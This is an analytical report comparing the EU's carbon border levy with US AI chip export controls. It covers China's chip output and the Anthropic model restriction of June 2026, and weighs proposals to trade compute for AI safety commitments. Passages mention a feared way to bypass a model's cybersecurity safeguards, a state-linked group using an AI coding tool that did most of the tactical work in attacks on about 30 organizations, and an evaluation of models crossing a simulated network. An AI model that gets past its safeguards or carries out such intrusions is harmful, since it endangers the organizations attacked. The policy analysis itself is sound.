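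Early signs of diversion are anecdotal. A director of Chandan Steel in Gujarat, which exports 40,000 tonnes a year, told Down To Earth (*EU’s carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure*) that the company had lost some small European customers. They used to buy 20 to 25 tonnes at a time and were switching to finished goods, which the EU's carbon levy does not yet cover. The managing director of another Indian manufacturer said the levy had not significantly affected the industry so far. The consultancy EY says the European and British levies are already reshaping steel trade, according to Silva (2026) in *UK and EU carbon border rules reshape steel trade flows*, but the British levy does not start until 2027. The EU's steel quotas and American steel tariffs redirect the same cargoes, so trade data for 2026 cannot show how much of any change is due to the carbon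 levies.

Exporters can divert steel more easily as Europe's share of the market falls. The EU uses about 7% of the world's steel, down from nearly 10% in the mid-2010s, when its total still included Britain. India alone now uses more. The decline matters less to a Turkish mill that depends on European customers than to a Chinese one that sells them a tiny part of its output. Bruegel's results show the same division between exposed countries, which respond, and the others, which have little reason to.

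### What China can make

China's alternative to imported AI chips is to make its own. Huawei is the largest Chinese producer, and SMIC, a Shanghai-based foundry, makes most of its chips. Most public estimates of Chinese production date from 2025. In June of that year, Jeffrey Kessler, then the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Press reports and industry analysts gave higher estimates, some several times his.

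Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, scored about 12,000 on the American measure of total processing performance. Nvidia's H200 scores about 16,000, and its Blackwell chips score more than twice that. The 910C reaches its score by joining two processors in one package, so each chip uses twice as much of SMIC's limited capacity as a single-processor chip would.

China's capacity to make advanced chips is limited mainly by lithography. ASML has never had permission to ship its most advanced machines to China, so SMIC uses an older type and exposes each layer of the chip several times. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of error. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that about 40% of Huawei's newest AI chips came out usable, up from 20% a year earlier. If a wafer has room for 60 processors, a yield of 40% gives 24 good ones and a yield of 60% gives 36. Raising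 the yield from 40% to 60% therefore adds as much output as buying 50% more machines.

Memory also limits China's production of AI chips. Huawei had depended on South Korean suppliers for high-bandwidth memory, and Washington barred its sale to China in December 2024. The Chinese company CXMT is developing its own version. Some chips counted as Chinese output also contained parts made abroad. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a processor made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI chip, apparently obtained through an intermediary. A count of Huawei chips therefore overstates what China could make if the coalition enforced its rules perfectly.

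Huawei announced successors for 2026 to 2028, so these figures may already understate its current products. They still help explain why experts who look at the same companies reach opposite conclusions.

### Why some see the gap closing and others see it widening

| Measure | Estimate | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Chinese brands supplied about 30% of AI chips sold in China in 2024 and 35% in the first half of 2025 (IDC) | Closing |
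| Processing power made per year | Huawei's output was equal to 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, with 2% forecast for 2027 (Council on Foreign Relations) | Widening |
| Installed computing power | The United States had about 75% of AI supercomputer capacity in March 2025 and China 15% (Epoch AI) | One date only |
| Quality of the best models | The American lead fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months (Stanford) | Closing |

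The first two rows can both be true. Suppose a Chinese company and a foreign rival start out making equally powerful chips. The Chinese company doubles its output from 300,000 chips to 600,000 without improving them, while the rival raises its output from five million to seven million and makes each new chip three times as powerful. The Chinese company's output rises from 6% of the rival's to 9% by number of chips, but falls from 6% to 3% by total processing power.

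The right measure depends on what the chips are for. A Chinese bank running a customer-service model needs enough chips of adequate quality, so the number available is a reasonable measure. For a company trying to train the best model in the world, total processing power and how fast the chips can exchange data matter more. Washington's stated aim of keeping a large lead fits the second purpose, and the controls look more successful by that measure.

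Estimates of installed computing power vary with what they include. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry estimate that the United States has 54% of the world's data-centre capacity, well below its 75% share of AI supercomputer capacity in Epoch's dataset. The lower figure covers all data centres, many of which do no AI work. Epoch's dataset covers only a minority of the world's AI chips, and Chinese companies have good reason not to publicise their largest clusters. Both figures also count chips by location, so neither attributes to China the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

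The figures on models come from Stanford's 2025 AI Index, as reported in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), which uses them to argue that technological leads do not last. They give the gap between the best American and Chinese models on a performance ranking in early 2024 and early 2025. The later figure is nearly two years old, and a single release can reopen a lead. Model performance is also weak evidence about Chinese chip factories, because Chinese developers trained many of their best models on Nvidia chips.

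### Software that needs fewer chips

Chinese developers can also get more out of the chips they have. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) reports that better methods halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality about every eight months. At that rate, the same model would need an eighth as much after two years.

The computing power needed to train a model of a given quality halves about every eight months, so a company with fewer chips reaches each level of quality later, but it still gets there. Suppose an American developer trains a model with all its computing power, and a Chinese developer has a tenth as much. If both know the same methods, the Chinese developer can match that model once the requirement has fallen to a tenth, which takes a little more than three halvings, or about 27 months. With half as much computing power, it would take eight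 months.

The American developer benefits from better methods too. By the time the Chinese company has caught up with the old model, its rival has used the same methods, and probably more chips, to train a better one. Efficiency alone therefore leaves the target behind by a fairly constant length of time, provided that the ratio of computing power stays the same. If the ratio grows, as the forecast for Huawei and Nvidia suggests, the delay grows too, which is roughly why Egan expected the gap between the two countries to widen.

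DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known counterexample. The Chinese company released it in January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI's o1, and it performed about as well. By the arithmetic above, a four-month lag means DeepSeek had about 70% as much computing power to put into its model as OpenAI had. That is possible, since OpenAI does not publish the figure. But Egan mentions a widespread belief that DeepSeek used what OpenAI had learned, perhaps by training on o1's answers, a technique called distillation. A follower that can copy needs less computing power than one that must discover the method itself.

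Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) treats DeepSeek's success as evidence that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, and recommends adding controls on access to cloud computing and to the models themselves. The evidence is less clear. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on Nvidia chips designed to comply with the American rules in force before Washington tightened them in October 2023. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Companies also need chips to run models for customers after training. Cheaper models attract more users, so greater efficiency may not reduce the total number of chips China wants.

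Even so, escape through efficiency is especially awkward for the coalition, because a published method is available to everyone almost immediately, while new factories take years and need machines from abroad. Efficiency gains will eventually defeat the controls if the purpose is to keep China from ever reaching a certain dangerous capability. If the purpose is only to gain time, the controls can still work, and the useful measure is how many months of delay they cause.

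### A half-life for leverage

The half-life of chokepoint leverage is the time until the damage a denial would do falls by half. The earlier formula for a withheld input can estimate it if damage is measured as the extra cost of the input.

Figures from the market research firm IDC imply that foreign suppliers had about 70% of AI chip sales in China in 2024 and 65% in the first half of 2025. With an elasticity of substitution of 3, losing all foreign suppliers would have raised the cost of computing power by 83% in 2024 and 69% in the first half of 2025. The midpoints of the two periods are nine months apart. If the extra cost keeps shrinking at the same rate, it will halve in about 35 months.

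The elasticity is a guess, but the half-life does not depend on it much. An elasticity of 2 gives 27 months and an elasticity of 6 gives 41. The shares matter more, since the half-life would be nearly five years if the foreign share had fallen only to 67%. The calculation also treats all chips as equal, assumes that Chinese suppliers could expand at the same cost, and ignores smuggled and rented chips.

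The most serious weakness of the three-year half-life is that the coalition itself changed the market shares. Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, halfway through the second period. When a government blocks foreign chips, the domestic share rises even if local factories make nothing extra. Most of the foreign chips on sale were also deliberately weakened versions that were easier for Huawei to compete with than Nvidia's best. The three-year figure therefore better reflects how fast Nvidia was losing the Chinese market than how fast China was learning to do without Nvidia. If the damage is measured by access to the most powerful chips, the forecast that Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia implies that American leverage was still growing, so a half-life cannot be calculated.

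The carbon levy has no equivalent figure, because a target that complies by pricing carbon does not reduce the levy's leverage. Europe's falling share of steel demand does reduce it, but slowly. The share fell from 10% to 7% in the ten years from the mid-2010s, which implies a half-life of about two decades, ignoring Britain's departure.

### What China would have done anyway

China wanted its own chip industry long before the United States restricted AI chips. It set up a national semiconductor investment fund in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, called for much greater self-sufficiency. Egan puts the fund's investment at close to $100 billion. Huawei introduced its first Ascend chips in 2018, a year before the United States blacklisted the company. By July 2022, three months before the first broad controls on AI chips, TechInsights had found that SMIC was making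 chips with features of the advanced 7-nanometre class.

Some of China's progress in chips before the US export controls of October 2022 may have been a response to earlier restrictions. Washington briefly cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, in 2018, and restricted the chipmaker SMIC in 2020. China has also come to dominate solar panels and batteries, where no coalition withheld the technology, so its industrial policy can succeed without such pressure.

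Studies of individual companies offer better evidence because they can compare companies that lost access with similar ones that did not. The New York Fed economists who measured the losses of American suppliers also reported that, after the controls, China increased domestic innovation and bought more from non-American companies with similar technology. Chinese executives told investors much the same in the earnings calls that Clayton and colleagues analysed. But Beijing directs subsidies to the companies that Washington cuts off, so a rise in their research may be due to either the subsidies or the controls. More patents or higher research budgets also do not necessarily mean better chips.

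The controls probably changed Chinese companies' purchases more than the state's ambitions. Before 2022, a Chinese cloud company had good reason to buy from Nvidia and little reason to help Huawei fix a worse product. Once it could not rely on Nvidia, it became a customer for Chinese chips, and chipmakers need such customers to find faults and pay for the next generation. But the restrictions on chipmaking machines limit how many chips those customers can get. A coalition that sold the chips but withheld the machines would weaken demand for Chinese chips while still limiting their supply. Washington moved some way towards that policy when it began considering licences for the H200 in January 2026, though Beijing can still tell its companies not to buy.

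## Statements, votes and surveys: how excluded states judge the two

Official statements and votes are better evidence of what excluded states think than their actions are, since a government may comply with pressure it considers unjust, or build its own chips for reasons unrelated to fairness. But governments that condemn the same measure often object to different things.

### What exporters object to in a carbon levy

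India accuses the EU of disguised protectionism. At COP30, the UN climate conference held in Brazil in November 2025, Indian negotiators said trade-restrictive climate measures were about "giving competitive advantage to industries in the Global North", according to Down To Earth's *COP30*. The BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, made a similar charge at its 2024 and 2025 summits.

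Another complaint is about who should pay for climate policy. The 1992 UN climate convention recognizes "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that every country should act but rich countries should do more. The levy makes no such distinction, since a tonne of carbon dioxide costs an importer the same whether the steel came from Japan or Zimbabwe. The Statesman's *India calls for equity, climate finance and justice at CoP30* reports that India told COP30 such measures violate the principle and disproportionately harm developing countries. But trade law generally requires the EU to treat countries equally, with some room for preferences for poorer ones.

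This dispute overlaps with a larger one about climate finance. Rich countries provided a record $136.7 billion in 2024, but Gabbatiss and Lempriere (2026), in *Bonn climate talks*, think the public part of that finance has probably fallen substantially since then because of aid cuts. Returning the levy's revenue to exporting countries would not make up for the cuts, because the revenue the Commission expects in 2030 is less than 2% of the 2024 total. It could still matter to a few poor countries that sell Europe a lot of metal.

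The poorest exporters add that they emitted little and cannot easily prove what they emit now. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people and produces about 4% of its carbon dioxide, yet the EU exempts no country for being poor. Suppose measuring and verifying a plant's emissions costs €20,000 a year whatever its size. A mill that sells 400,000 tonnes of steel to Europe would pay five cents a tonne, while a foundry that sells 400 tonnes would pay €50 a tonne, more than the €48 carbon charge in the earlier steel example.

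Finally, many governments object that the EU acted alone. Each complaint calls for a different remedy.

| Objection | What would answer it | What the EU offers |
|---|---|---|
| The levy protects European industry | The same carbon cost for imports and European goods | A reduction that matches European free allowances |
| Rich countries should do more | A lower charge for poorer countries, or money | Climate aid, but no exemption |
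| Small exporters cannot prove their emissions | Help with measuring and verification | Guidance, and an exemption for small importers |
| The EU decided alone | A negotiated agreement | Talks at UN meetings |

At COP30 the EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, said the EU was "more than happy to discuss" the levy but denied that it was a unilateral trade measure, calling it "part of our climate toolbox", according to Carbon Brief's *COP30* (2025). The EU's main defence is that importers pay the same carbon price as European producers. This is a good reply to the charge of protectionism, but it does not answer the complaint about differentiated responsibility, which is that a poor country should not face the same price.

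### How COP30 and COP31 dealt with trade measures

In 2024 China asked the UN climate body, on behalf of Brazil, South Africa, India and itself, to put trade measures such as the CBAM on that year's conference agenda. The request failed after a long debate, according to The Week's *Developing nations slam 'unfair' climate-linked unilateral trade measures at COP29* (2024).

Carbon Brief reports that at COP30 the Like-Minded Developing Countries, a group that includes China and India, wanted trade measures to become a recurring agenda item. The African Group proposed that countries report their trade measures to the UN climate body, and Tuvalu supported a dialogue. Governments agreed to hold three annual dialogues from 2026 to 2028, followed by a high-level event. They also repeated a sentence from the 1992 UN climate convention, which says that climate measures, "including unilateral ones",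 should not be a means of arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. India can read that sentence as condemning the EU's carbon border levy, while the EU can read it as permitting a levy that does not discriminate.

Negotiators dropped more specific language. A draft on helping workers through the energy transition noted "with concern" the levy's possible effects, but the final decision did not mention trade.

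The first dialogue took place in Bonn on 13 June 2026. According to Down To Earth's *Bonn climate conference 2026*, developing countries asked for assessments of trade measures, finance, technology transfer and help building expertise. The EU and other developed countries argued that trade rules and sustainability requirements can help clean technologies grow. Most of the developing countries' requests are compatible with keeping a levy, so their joint position was milder than India's accusation of protectionism.

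At COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, the presidency published a first draft of the main decision on 16 November 2026. It called on developed countries to end unilateral climate-related trade measures before the end of 2027, according to Infobae's *La COP31 deja pendientes definiciones clave para el comercio internacional* (2026). The presidency had compiled the draft from the parties' proposals, as Down To Earth's *COP31* explains, so it was not an agreed position. The Like-Minded Developing Countries, the Arab Group and Russia rejected it, objecting to new mandates and an electrification target among other things. The call on trade evidently did not win them over, although they are the levy's strongest critics.

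The conference ended without an overall agreement, so it made no decision on trade measures. The EU said publicly that it could not accept a text that omitted a clear commitment on fossil fuels and overemphasized carbon capture, according to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*. But sources in the Turkish presidency said Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels and the EU had then objected to the trade provisions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. The presidency had a failed summit to explain, so its account needs some caution, but the EU also had a reason to prefer arguing publicly about fossil fuels rather than its levy.

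UN climate conferences decide by consensus, so no vote shows how many governments wanted the levy to end or how strongly. Governments did vote in the shipping talks, which left a much clearer record.

### China's charge of containment, and the states in between

China objects that the United States is using chip controls to hold it back. In March 2023 President Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. American officials describe the controls as narrow measures to protect national security, but Sullivan's stated aim of keeping as large a lead as possible makes the charge hard to dismiss. Better paperwork or lower default values could not resolve China's objection to the purpose of the controls.

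Countries in the middle group of the AI Diffusion Rule had a more limited complaint. In January 2025 two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said they were concerned about the limits on some EU members and called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. They objected to those countries' placement but did not ask Washington to stop ranking buyers or to sell chips to China.

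India's position is less consistent. *India Reaffirms Commitment to Equity, Climate Justice and Multilateralism at CoP30* (High Commission of India, Pretoria, 2025), the government's summary of its COP30 statements, calls technology access "a Right, not a Bargaining Tool". India was talking about climate technology, but tiered access to chips would violate the same principle. India nevertheless joined Pax Silica, whose members promise to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern.

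In November 2026 Washington named Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand as diversion risks. They have to seek American licences for chips while deciding how openly to criticize the rule, so mild statements from them would be weak evidence of consent. Malaysia has particular reason to complain. In July 2025 it began requiring permits to export American AI chips, which should have helped to stop diversion, but Washington still listed it 16 months later.

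### The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models

The United States has also briefly cut off its allies. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June it announced that the US government had told it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that an American official confirmed a Commerce Department export control directive. This was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The government was worried about a possible way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written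 support for the government's position.

Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, including Americans, and kept its older models available. The restriction lasted 18 days. The administration lifted it on 30 June after a review, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

Woodward and Rogoyski, academics at the University of Surrey in England, write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. They conclude that a producing state can withdraw access within days and "without regard to alliances". They advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control, and pool resources with their neighbours.

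Their paper is good evidence of how the episode looked to British experts, but it does not represent the British government. The EU joined Pax Silica that same month, so the restriction did not stop it from moving closer to Washington, at least formally. A government can join a coalition because it distrusts the leader, hoping that membership will make a future cut-off less likely.

### China's rival offer

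China presents itself as the country that will share AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in October 2023, opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI expertise. The resolution had more than 140 sponsors, but the United States also supported it, so governments could back it without choosing between the two powers. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for AI cooperation.

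Open models give the offer some substance. A government that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them whatever Beijing or Washington later decides. But large models need a lot of hardware, so a country that escapes American control over models in this way may still need chips that Washington controls. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips, not counting the extra memory the model needs while running.

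The open alternative also lags behind. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a joint British and American government assessment from July 2026 that tested models on a simulated corporate network, which attackers had to cross in 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. China also restricts exports of the minerals and magnets that other countries need, which limits its promise of openness.

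### Shared goals and relative advantage

One argument for treating the two kinds of pressure differently is that climate clubs pursue a shared goal, while AI coalitions pursue an advantage over other countries. Everyone benefits from a more stable climate, and nearly every state accepted that goal in the Paris Agreement. On this view, it is therefore fair to make free riders contribute, and coercion can be legitimate. But one country's technological lead means that others are behind, and no target could reasonably agree to a rule whose purpose is to keep it there, so the argument concludes that coercion to preserve a lead rests only on power.

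Three questions help test the argument: whether the target can comply, whether it benefits from complying, and whether it had a say in the rule.

Most steel exporters can comply with the carbon levy, since their mills can cut emissions or their governments can price carbon, though small plants in poor countries may be unable to prove that they have complied. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, companies in the middle group could earn more chips by meeting security conditions, but no action by Beijing would have moved China out of the barred group. Washington has since allowed case-by-case licences with conditions for sellers and buyers, but these do not specify what policy change would end the controls.

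Whether a country gains from complying with a climate measure depends on what others do. In the earlier example, cutting a tonne costs a country €50 and spares it €2 of damage. If 50 such countries each cut a tonne, each pays €50 and avoids €100 of damage. The levy alone will not produce cooperation on that scale, and states also disagree about how ambitious the goal should be. In Nordhaus's model, South Africa's best carbon price is about a quarter of the EU's. A country can therefore share the EU's goal and still have good reason to resist its price.

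Neither Brussels nor Washington gave outsiders a vote. By contrast, outsiders helped write the ozone treaty's later rules, and India and China obtained a fund before they joined. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) argues that people expected to comply with rules should have some part in shaping them. He criticizes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for democracies to coordinate AI regulation, share chips among themselves and restrict adversaries' access. Ryan argues that developing countries appear in the proposal only as recipients of benefits.

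| Measure and target | Can the target comply? | Does it benefit if it does? | Did it have a say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon levy, large steel exporter | Yes | Partly, and more if others act too | No, but it can complain to the WTO |
| Carbon levy, small plant in a poor country | Only with help | Lower charges, if it can pay for verification | No, but its government can complain |
| AI Diffusion Rule, middle group | Companies could | Yes, with more chips | No |
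| Chip controls, China | No | No | No |

China has the strongest complaint by this test. But the middle group had about as much chance to comply as a small exporter has under the levy, even though the group faced being denied an input and the exporter faces a tax. Legitimacy seems to depend more on the terms on offer than on the kind of leverage.

### Two replies

India replies that levies also give the countries imposing them an advantage over others. Europe's steel and fertiliser producers support the CBAM because it protects them from cheaper imports, and the revenue goes to Europe. The EU does waive the charge for Switzerland, which prices carbon through a market linked to the EU's own, and this would be hard to explain if protection were the only aim. But Switzerland is rich, and a poor country that priced carbon would still face the EU's separate steel quotas. The levy serves both climate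 and protectionist aims, and its protective effect will grow as the charge rises.

Defenders of chip controls reply that denying access to chips can serve a shared interest in safety. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's coding tool to attack about 30 organizations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People in every country, including China, would benefit if such systems were harder for criminals and hostile agencies to obtain.

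This is a serious argument, but it doesn't fit the controls Washington has adopted. The June restriction depended on nationality, so an American hacker could have kept access that a Danish hospital's security team had lost. A 25% fee on H200 sales does not make the chips less dangerous. A policy aimed only at safety would let buyers in any country qualify by meeting the same conditions. Ryan adds that checking for danger requires access to the places where the risks are, including countries outside a coalition, and those countries have little reason to grant access if the coalition shuts them out.

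### What official statements hide

Governments use public complaints to bargain, and allies in the same group may want different things. At COP30 Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Like-Minded Developing Countries, said that trade measures would "exacerbate poverty" (Kung, 2025, *Unilateral trade measures hinder climate ambition*). Saudi Arabia is a rich oil exporter with its own reasons to oppose climate policy, while India, another member, wants to sell steel. India also accepted the levy in its trade deal with the EU, in return for a claim to any easier terms that others get. This suggests that India objects to the levy's terms at least as much as to the principle.

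Silence is also hard to interpret, because a state may keep quiet to protect its chip licences or its climate aid. Governments also speak for exporters more readily than for the people who would benefit from lower emissions or AI that is harder to misuse.

Surveys could fill part of this gap, but few directly cover either measure. Opinion research on the levy has focused on Europeans, who benefit from its revenue. The ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore regularly asks officials, academics and business people in Southeast Asia which power they would choose if they had to align with one. Respondents narrowly chose China in 2024 and the United States in 2025. The question combines trade, security and everything else, so the answers cannot show what respondents think of chip controls.

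A survey experiment could test the shared-goal argument directly. Researchers would describe the same trade penalty to random groups of people in India, Brazil or Malaysia, changing only whether its purpose was to cut emissions or to keep a technological lead, whether the country could earn an exemption, and whether it had helped write the rule. If the purpose mattered most, approval would be much lower for the technological-lead version, even when an exemption was available. If having a say mattered most, people would approve of an EU climate penalty little more than a US chip control, since their country helped write neither.

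## Proposals to offer compute in exchange for AI safety commitments

The United States has not specified any policy that China could adopt to end the American chip controls, which is a large part of China's case that they are illegitimate. Several researchers propose making chip controls work more like a climate club. Suppliers would sell advanced chips to any state that required its AI developers to follow safety rules, and to no others.

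The reasoning is similar to that about free riding on emissions cuts. As *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out, a state that regulates AI alone may weaken its own industry and still face the same hazards from systems built elsewhere.

No government has fully tried offering compute in exchange for AI safety commitments. The AI Diffusion Rule came closest, but its conditions were meant to protect chips from theft and diversion and had little to do with how safely a buyer developed AI. The proposals can help identify what a club built on chip supply would need, but they are not evidence that states would join one.

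### Four versions of the bargain

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a coalition whose members would make three commitments. They would regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) to prevent catastrophes, and share the benefits of safe systems, especially with poorer countries. They would also stop non-members from undercutting the rules, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing.

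Belfield models his Secure Chips Agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets members export nuclear material only to states that comply with international safeguards. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body to certify governments, much as international bodies already assess how governments regulate airlines and shipping.

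The fourth proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is much stricter. It calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The halt could last decades.

| Proposal | Who supplies | What the recipient promises | Who checks | What a breach cuts off |
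|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | The United States and its democratic allies | Safety rules for frontier AI, and help with denying chips to non-members | A central body, other members and national intelligence agencies | Frontier chips and AI systems |
| Secure Chips Agreement | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Regulation that meets international safeguards, and tracking of its chips | An International AI Agency | Large purchases of the newest chips, until the state complies again |
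| Certification of governments | Certified states | Licences for large training runs, AI companies and big data centres | An International AI Organization | Access to certified states' markets and to their chips |
| Superintelligence agreement | The coalition led by the United States and China | No training above a set size, and no research towards superintelligence | Coalition inspectors and national intelligence agencies | Chips and chipmaking machines, followed by sanctions or stronger action |

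O'Keefe would let poorer members help decide what they receive, which might be cheap access to AI models, help with adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity or cash. He also warns that generosity is risky, because a state could accept chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them.

Belfield's answer to this problem is that chips age quickly. A state that breaks the rules keeps the chips it has, but within a few years it can no longer compete with developers who buy each new generation. Suppliers can therefore punish a breach by stopping sales.

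Trager and colleagues propose that certified states refuse goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and say they could also refuse to sell those countries chips. An optional rule would make these bans a condition of certification, so a state that kept trading with uncertified countries could lose its own certificate. In the earlier backfilling example, a supplier earned an extra $3.8 billion a year by selling while its partner withheld. Under this rule, the supplier would stop selling if losing its certificate cost more than that.

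Under this proposal, members would have to act together to avoid punishing a violator, whereas most agreements require them to act together to punish one. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this could also make the agreement fragile, because the departure of one or two large markets might lead others to leave.

Their import ban would also be hard to enforce, because a customs officer cannot tell whether an uncertified AI system helped design a shirt. The ozone treaty's members gave up a planned ban on goods made with CFCs for much the same reason.

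Scher and colleagues' limits are easier to check because they apply to the number of calculations used to train a model. The limits would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the upper limit. The proposal would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site. If each chip did 500 trillion useful calculations a second, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one.

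Better AI methods would weaken these limits. If methods keep improving at the recent rate, in two years the same 16 chips could do in about five months what now takes them four years. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into AI methods too. They acknowledge that this restriction is controversial and that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

### Controlling the market for AI services

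A coalition could also put pressure on AI developers through their customers. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) propose that democracies make market access depend on verifiable safety and take border measures against uncertified AI services. They consider control over inputs temporary leverage, which fits the signs that a country with a strong industrial base can gradually replace the inputs it is denied.

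They argue that AI keeps making work cheaper to produce, but people still need time to check it. Suppose a European company sells an engineering report for €100, including €70 for an engineer to check what the AI wrote. A foreign company that skips the check can sell its report for €30, and other people bear some of the losses if a bridge fails. A border rule against unchecked services would remove that advantage, much as the CBAM removes the advantage of a steel mill that pays no carbon price.

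This also makes the coalition expensive to maintain. If people who can check AI's work are scarce, verified services will cost more, and the coalition's own companies will want to buy cheaper, unverified ones. A member could defect by certifying services too easily.

The EU's AI Act, which also binds foreign companies that sell in Europe, is the nearest existing case. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, explain that the Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as having "systemic risk". Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model.

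Unlike the proposed coalition, the AI Act sets requirements for models and companies, not governments. A developer from a country with no AI law can sell in Europe if its model complies, just as a clean steel mill in a country with no carbon price pays little under the CBAM. The Act therefore gives foreign companies a reason to be careful but their governments little reason to regulate.

Regulation through market access also leaves large gaps. The EU AI Act excludes systems sold solely for military, defence or national-security purposes, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). A company that trains a dangerous model and uses it only at home, outside Europe, loses nothing by being shut out of the European market. A chip supplier could still refuse to equip that company.

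### How long a pause between rivals could last

A government may accept safety rules and later break them in secret. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem for two rival countries that agree to pause frontier AI development. It uses the model to examine Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China to pause for five years starting in 2035.

In his main example, one country is six months behind the other. If the trailing country secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up rather than six, because much of its progress comes from copying the leader and it has less to copy as the gap closes.

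The leader proposes an amount of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, both countries race. Each country gets a payoff of 1 from racing and 2.5 from pausing together, before paying for monitoring. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if its rival does not respond in time. If inspectors catch it early enough, the rival restarts its own programme and the payoff falls to 1.

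If the chance of being caught in time is *p*, cheating yields an average payoff of 3.2 − 2.2*p*. Cheating stops being worthwhile once *p* reaches about 32%, so inspectors can deter it without being nearly certain of catching it. At that detection rate, however, a secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time.

Inspectors also need more resources when they have less time. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so the later a follower cheats, the more compute it has and the faster it catches up. The table uses Gan's figures.

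| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Payoff from pausing after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Each country gains 1.5 more from pausing together than from racing, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. The cost of monitoring reaches that limit after 18.9 months, when the follower could catch up in 6.9 months. The gap between the two countries' AI systems stays the same throughout, so a government that watched only the gap would miss the danger.

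Halving the cost of monitoring makes the agreement last 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents any agreement. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, the pause becomes safer and more valuable, and lasts 25.5 months. A two-month delay in restarting after an alarm shortens the original period to 10.9 months. Agreement is hardest to reach when the countries are nearly equal. A follower with as much compute as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and the two countries would never agree at the original monitoring cost.

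Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts for a real treaty. The payoffs also assume that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss, but in the model a leader that restarted on schedule after three years would still be the first to build AI better than top human experts. Racing can still happen even when an agreement would benefit both countries. The finding that growing compute shortens the time available to respond is more robust.

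In Gan's model, the last date at which the countries would still cooperate falls from month 18.9 to month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months instead of every six. Gan does not model chip sales, but a supplier that rewards a rival's restraint with chips would be giving it the means to cheat faster. It would be safer to send the chips only to data centres that inspectors can visit, or to offer cash or access to models that run on the supplier's own computers.

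### Why safety is harder to trade than carbon

The carbon levy depends on a unit that everyone accepts. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever mill releases it, and engineers can estimate how many tonnes a mill emits. AI safety has no such unit. Compute thresholds measure the size of a training run, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is.

The proposed thresholds also differ enormously. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed treaty proposals whose lowest thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

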